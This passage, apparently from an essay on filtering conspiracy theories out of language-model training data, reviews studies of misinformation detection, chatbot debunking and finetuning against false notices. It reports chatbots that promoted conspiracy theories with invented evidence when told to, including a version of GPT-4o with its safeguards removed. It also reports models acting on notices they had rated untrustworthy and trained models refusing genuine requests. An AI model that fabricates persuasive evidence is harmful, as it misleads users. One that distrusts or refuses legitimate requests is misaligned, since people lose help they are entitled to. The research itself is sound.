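If the hypothesis is right, a conspiracy filter would least affect the framing, which developers probably most want to suppress, and could greatly affect the facts that a good answer needs. A stricter filter could remove every mention of the Moon-hoax theory, including jokes, so the model would first encounter the theory when a user brought it up.

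### Recognizing a falsehood without knowing the facts

A model in that position might still notice that something is wrong. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, using ordinary facts rather than conspiracy theories. They altered facts from the public database Wikidata and had a language model write passages supporting the false versions. They first asked each test model the underlying question to see whether it knew the true answer, then asked it whether the passage was misinformation.

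GPT-4o identified 91.4% of the simplest false passages when it had learned the relevant fact and 88.2% when it had not. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 57.2% and 43.8%. Having learned the fact made a bigger difference when the passage also gave its subject a new description that made the false fact fit. Qwen identified 57.5% of those passages when it had learned the fact and 35.9% when it had not.

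These rates count only the false passages that a model flagged, so a model that labeled every passage misinformation would score 100%. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights flagged 73% of the simplest passages whose facts it had learned, while one with 7 billion flagged 14%, possibly because the smaller model applies the label more readily. The experiment still suggests that recognition gets worse without the relevant knowledge but does not disappear. Recognizing framings should depend less on that knowledge, since a model can identify the CONSPIR traits in a passage without having learned whether its claims are true.

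Having learned the correct answer was also not enough to protect a model from false text. When Peng and colleagues gave models one false passage and a question they had previously answered correctly, the models kept to the correct answer less than 20% of the time. When a true passage was supplied alongside the false one, the models generally followed the one that agreed with what they had already learned, and larger models did so more strongly. A conspiracy article from a web search might therefore mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly, and adding a fact-check to the search results might help.

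Reference material can also make up for some missing knowledge. In another test, the model received a Wikipedia description of the passage's subject, wrote its own account from it, and decided whether the passage or its account was more likely to be misinformation. This raised Llama 3 8B's detection rate for the simplest passages from 18.2% to 70.7%. But choosing between two texts is an easier task, and guessing would be right about half the time.

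### Rebutting a theory newer than the model

The strongest evidence that a model can refute a theory it has not memorized comes from the days after two shootings. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants included 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 about the second. Each described what they thought had happened and why. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second experiment) then tried to talk some of them out of their views.

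Both events happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers described them in the system prompt. They distinguished confirmed facts, circulating claims that investigators had debunked, and open questions, such as the gunman's motive. In the first experiment, the prompt was the model's only source of information about the event. In the second, the model could also search the web to verify facts.

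On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' belief in their own theories fell more in these conversations than in a control group that debated cats and dogs with the model, by 6.95 points in the first experiment and 7.48 in the second. Another group read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event. The conversations lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the model's arguments had an effect beyond that of the facts alone.

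The model also argued differently when it had fewer facts. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting, the share of the model's sentences that used facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. More of its sentences were cautions about what was still unknown, questions to the participant, or recommendations of reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued about that killing much as it did about older theories.

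A model therefore does not need to have memorized a theory to rebut it, as long as someone supplies the theory and the relevant facts. This partly supports filtering, since a developer could keep fact-checks in a searchable database instead of training the model on them. But a filtered model might not do as well. Gemini had presumably learned from its training data what a "false flag" is and how theories about earlier assassinations went, which may have helped it use the facts. Investigators and journalists also had to establish those facts before anyone could put them in a prompt.

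What a model learned in training can also interfere with its use of newer information. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. A fall in belief also doesn't prove that the rebuttal was good, because the researchers had instructed the model to persuade. Costello and colleagues point out that some unfolding events will turn out to be real conspiracies, and they hope such conversations fail to persuade people in those cases.

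### The same knowledge used for and against a theory

A model that knows enough to rebut a theory may use the same knowledge to promote it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In all but one experiment, the researchers told the chatbot it could invent evidence. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

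| Chatbot | Attempted promotion when told to | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, promotion and debunking moved average belief by about the same amount, but debunking was more likely to produce very large changes. With the unprotected version of GPT-4o, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. One participant's rating of the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after standard GPT-4o argued for it with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after a second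 conversation corrected the false claims. Across participants, corrections left average belief below where it had started.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two thirds of the effect of promotion and left debunking almost unchanged. Fact-checking rated 5.9% of the model's claims in support of the theories false, down from 22.8%. In some conversations, the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. To follow such an instruction, a model has to be able to identify which claims are likely to be true. A developer who removed the facts along with the theories might therefore make this safeguard less effective.

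The instruction didn't remove the effect entirely, because a model can mislead with true statements. It can select suggestive facts, leave out their context and arrange them to imply a plot. A program that checks statements one at a time would miss this because each one is true. Catching it would require a model that can recognize conspiracy framing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models. When told to promote a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among participants it was supposed to persuade, and only 3.6% of the claims it made in support of the theories were false.

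This is good evidence that a model can know enough to refute conspiracy theories and still rarely promote them, even under direct instructions. A model ignorant of the theories could not have written those rebuttals. The study does not show whether data filtering, post-training or something else was responsible. The results for other companies' models show that the behaviour didn't come automatically with greater ability. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

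### Training a model to distrust false information

Instead of removing false claims, a developer can train a model to resist them. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested this with false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, which are only a distant proxy for conspiracy theories. They paired each of 196 false notices with a genuine one from the same invented organization. Five models rated how credible a notice was, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so. The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. Recognition alone did not stop them, just as it did not stop GPT-4o from polishing a conspiracy framing for a user.

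The researchers then finetuned two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. They finetuned control models on only the genuine notices. They then tested all the models on 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests.

| Model and training | Acted on real attacks | Acted correctly on genuine requests |
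|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, false and genuine notices | 15.5% | 83.9% |

The training helped both models, but Gemma then failed on about one in six genuine requests. Much of the protection depended on first asking for a credibility rating. Without that question, the trained models acted on 70.9% and 43.8% of the attacks, and for Llama the benefit varied a lot between training runs. Adding a warning to the prompt took fewer resources than training but could interfere more with legitimate use. It reduced the share of false notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

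A model that gives false information lower credibility ratings may have become better at telling it from genuine information, or it may be rating everything lower. If it takes one point off every rating, it looks more sceptical but ranks the texts exactly as before. Kanaan and colleagues distinguish these two changes, and in their tests on general news and public information, most warnings and examples lowered ratings overall more than they improved the model's ability to tell false information from genuine. For Gemma 2 27B, even an unrelated message in the prompt lowered the average rating by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale for genuine information, but by only 0.19 for model-written narratives.

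Indiscriminate distrust would be an especially bad side effect when the topic is conspiracy theories, because it resembles the overriding suspicion in the CONSPIR list. A model trained to treat all text as unreliable might rate the engineers' report on a collapsed bridge as no more reliable than a blog that calls the report a cover-up. The training data would need to include accurate official statements that the model should accept, and some false ones, since officials have sometimes lied.

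### Understanding why people believe

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model understands believers. The closest is the analysis of Gemini's messages in the conversations about the two shootings. GPT-4o sorted Gemini's sentences by strategy, and one category was building rapport, for example by telling a participant that scepticism about such an event is understandable. GPT-4o's labels agreed with the majority of human coders in about 92% of cases. But a chatbot can tell anyone that their scepticism is understandable, whatever led them to distrust the authorities.

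The evidence on removal is limited but discouraging. Some of Makovska and Fletcher's unlearned models failed even to summarize the narratives they no longer endorsed, and a model that can't describe a belief is unlikely to explain why people hold it. Corso and colleagues' experiments with listed beliefs showed that ordinary models contain some information about believers.

A model probably learns much of what makes a conspiracy theory convincing from believers' writing. A fact-check explains why a claim is false but has less reason to describe what drew people to it, such as an earlier lie by the same agency or a doctor who dismissed a patient's symptoms. Forum threads contain many such stories, and a filter targeting text that affirms the theories would remove a lot of them. The filtered model might still recognize the Moon-hoax theory and correctly explain why the flag appears to wave,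 yet misjudge what a particular believer needed to hear. A researcher could measure the loss by asking models trained with and without those threads to predict believers' answers to survey questions, then comparing the predictions with the actual answers.

Information in the prompt can replace some of this understanding and some of the facts. Before the conversation began, participants in the experiments on the two shootings wrote down what had convinced them, and Gemini could respond to those reasons. A user who asks only whether the Moon landings were real gives the model much less information.
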